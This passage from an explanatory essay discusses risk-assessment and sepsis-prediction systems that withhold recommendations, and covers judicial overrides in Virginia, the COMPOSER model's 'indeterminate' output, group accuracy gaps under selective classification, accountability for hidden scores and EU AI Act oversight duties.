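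But the designer's ratio is not always the better one. Young offenders in Virginia had high risk scores because youth strongly predicts crime, yet judges often spared them prison. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. In effect, the judges set a higher c_I for imprisoning a young person needlessly. If c_I is twice as high for a young offender as for an adult, the threshold in the running case rises from 20% to 33%.

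The score still made sentencing harsher for young offenders. Relative to older offenders, their chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences by 12%. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that these increases would have been 15 points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation. In the version published in 2024, they conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

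This makes overrides hard to interpret. A designer who counts every departure from the score as a mistake will recommend prison for young offenders more often, even if judges deliberately spare them. The mid-Atlantic study has less of this problem, because the law there lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also found similar results within groups defined by age, race and the seriousness of the charge.

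### A sepsis model that returns "indeterminate"

A system can also withhold a recommendation when a case is too unlike its training data. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe one such model, COMPOSER, in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment can save lives. The researchers developed and tested it on records of 515,720 patients from two American healthcare systems. COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" instead of a prediction if a patient's data look unfamiliar, which might be due to a faulty measurement, missing tests or a kind of patient who was rare in the training data.

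COMPOSER detects such cases with conformal prediction, the method behind the shortlists described earlier. It compares the patient with past patients who had sepsis and with past patients who did not. If the patient resembles neither group closely enough, the shortlist is empty and the model makes no prediction.

Withholding predictions for unfamiliar patients differs from withholding them near a decision threshold. The system still gives a prediction for a familiar patient with a borderline risk, but withholds it for an unfamiliar patient however extreme the estimate would have been. The choice of error costs therefore has less effect on which patients are indeterminate, though it still determines when a prediction should trigger an alert.

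*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares outcomes before and after two emergency departments in San Diego began sending COMPOSER's alerts to nurses. The study covered 6,217 adults with sepsis between January 2021 and April 2023. After the change, the in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier data, a relative fall of 17%.

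Without a comparison group from the same period, other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the fall, as could the pandemic, which changed greatly over those years. Alerts may also change which patients are diagnosed with sepsis. Suppose 112 of 1,000 sepsis patients used to die. If alerts lead doctors to diagnose another 200 patients with mild sepsis, two of whom die, the death rate falls from 11.2% to 9.5% even though no one has been saved.

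The hospitals introduced the alerts and the option to abstain together, so the result also does not show whether returning "indeterminate" helped. Testing that would require a comparison with a version that always made a prediction. As with a missing score in court, nurses need a separate message for indeterminate patients. Otherwise, the patients the model is least able to assess may look the safest.

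Child protection offers stronger evidence that showing a score can help. In a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the workers who screened reports of maltreatment could see a risk score. But the trial compared showing the score with withholding it, so it does not show whether withholding it only in some cases would have worked better.

### When silence widens gaps between groups

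Many systems withhold predictions when the model's confidence is low. This usually makes the remaining predictions more accurate on average, but it can make them less accurate for some groups. Suppose a hospital's model is right for 90 of 100 patients in group A and 80 of 100 in group B, and the hospital withholds the 20 least confident predictions in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
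| Right if the model predicts for all 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Right among the 20 hidden predictions | 12 | 18 |
| Right among the 80 shown | 78 (97.5%) | 62 (77.5%) |

Accuracy across both groups rises from 85% to 87.5%, but the gap between the groups doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points. In group A, the model's errors tend to be low-confidence predictions, so hiding those predictions removes most of the errors. In group B, most errors are high-confidence predictions. This could happen if a disease causes different symptoms in group B and the model has learned to classify those symptoms as harmless.

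Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this effect on image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They also found that abstaining helped every group when the models were trained to have similar accuracy across groups. Equalising the number of hidden predictions does not achieve this, as the example shows.

Patients are affected by the final decision, including when the prediction is hidden. Suppose doctors follow every prediction they see, and are right 90% of the time when they see none. They will then be right for 96 patients in group A but still only 80 in group B. The model was already right 90% of the time on the group B patients whose predictions were hidden, so doctors do no better on them, and they still follow the model's confident errors on the others. The hospital should therefore hide predictions where doctors do better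 than the model within each group, and low confidence does not reliably identify those cases.

Abstaining on unfamiliar patients creates a different gap, because groups with more such patients benefit less. Suppose a sepsis system prevents two deaths per 100 patients when it makes a prediction, but returns "indeterminate" for 5% of one group and 20% of another. It will then prevent 1.9 deaths per 100 patients in the first group and 1.6 in the second. Requiring a prediction for every patient might not help the second group, since the added predictions could be wrong, and better data on such patients would help more.

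When a court's risk-assessment system gives no recommendation, the effect on different groups also depends on how judges use their discretion. Virginia's risk score did not detectably change racial disparities across the state, though the estimates are also consistent with a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to show leniency to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Part of the disparity therefore arose among high-scoring defendants, for whom the system gave no recommendation.

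Discretion can also protect a group from a harsh algorithm. In Dane County, the formula alone would have made less accurate decisions than the judge for non-white arrestees, although it does not use race. The comparison was inconclusive for white arrestees and for women. When the judge saw the formula's recommendations and could reject them, accuracy did not change significantly for any of these groups.

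An average effect of zero can hide effects in opposite directions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* found suggestive evidence that the assessment helped women avoid needlessly harsh decisions but made the judge stricter with men whom it rated risky. A court that withheld the assessment from everyone might therefore help some men and harm some women. The evidence is too weak to justify different rules for men and women, but a court can check the effects on each group before it adopts a rule.

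### Who answers for a hidden score

Withholding a score changes what the decision-maker can reasonably be held responsible for. Suppose a hospital hides mid-range sepsis scores because its doctors do better without them. A doctor sends a patient home, the patient dies, and the records show that the model had estimated a 25% risk. The doctor could not have used that estimate, so the people who chose to hide it should answer for that choice. The doctor is still responsible for how they used the information they had.

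A hospital's best defence of a rule that hides scores is that it reduces harm overall, but this may be hard to accept after a death. Suppose the rule prevents 30 errors in every 1,000 cases and causes 10. The hospital can search its records for patients whom a score might have saved, but it cannot identify the 30 who benefited. Managers who fear blame will then prefer to show every score, even when doing so harms more patients. The people who design the system face much the same problem as a doctor who is afraid to overrule a machine.

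To defend the rule, the hospital needs evidence from before the harm occurred. It should record who approved the rule, which error costs they assumed, and how doctors performed with and without the scores. It should also keep the hidden scores, because without them nobody can check whether the rule works or which groups its errors affect. Deleting them might reduce the hospital's exposure to lawsuits, but would also prevent the hospital from finding and correcting a harmful rule.

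As a compromise, a hospital could hide the score but let doctors open it if they want, much as Virginia's judges could turn to a later page. This respects doctors' authority, but it brings back some of the pressure that hiding the score removed, because a lawyer could ask why the doctor did not look. If the hospital instead shows the score only after the doctor has recorded a decision, and the two disagree, the doctor must either stand by the decision or change it, with the disagreement on record.

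Defendants and patients also have an interest in knowing about the rule for withholding or altering recommendations. Private companies sell some courts risk scores without revealing how they work, so defendants cannot contest them. Stevenson and Doleac note that American courts have done little to restrict this practice. Even a score that the judge never sees can affect the decision. If judges know that the system hides only low scores, for example, they can infer that a missing score was low. The defendant should then be able to find out what the missing score indicated and whether the system applied its rule correctly.

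Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many medical devices and some tools that help courts apply the law. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (the Act's term for overreliance) and decide not to use the system.

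The article does not require a system to give a recommendation in every case, so withholding some recommendations seems compatible with it. Withholding them secretly is harder to defend, because people cannot properly interpret a blank screen if they don't know that the system may be hiding a score. A system that restricts which answers a doctor may choose, as some shortlists do, is also in tension with the doctor's power to disregard its output.

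Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, so a court or hospital should check which dates currently apply.
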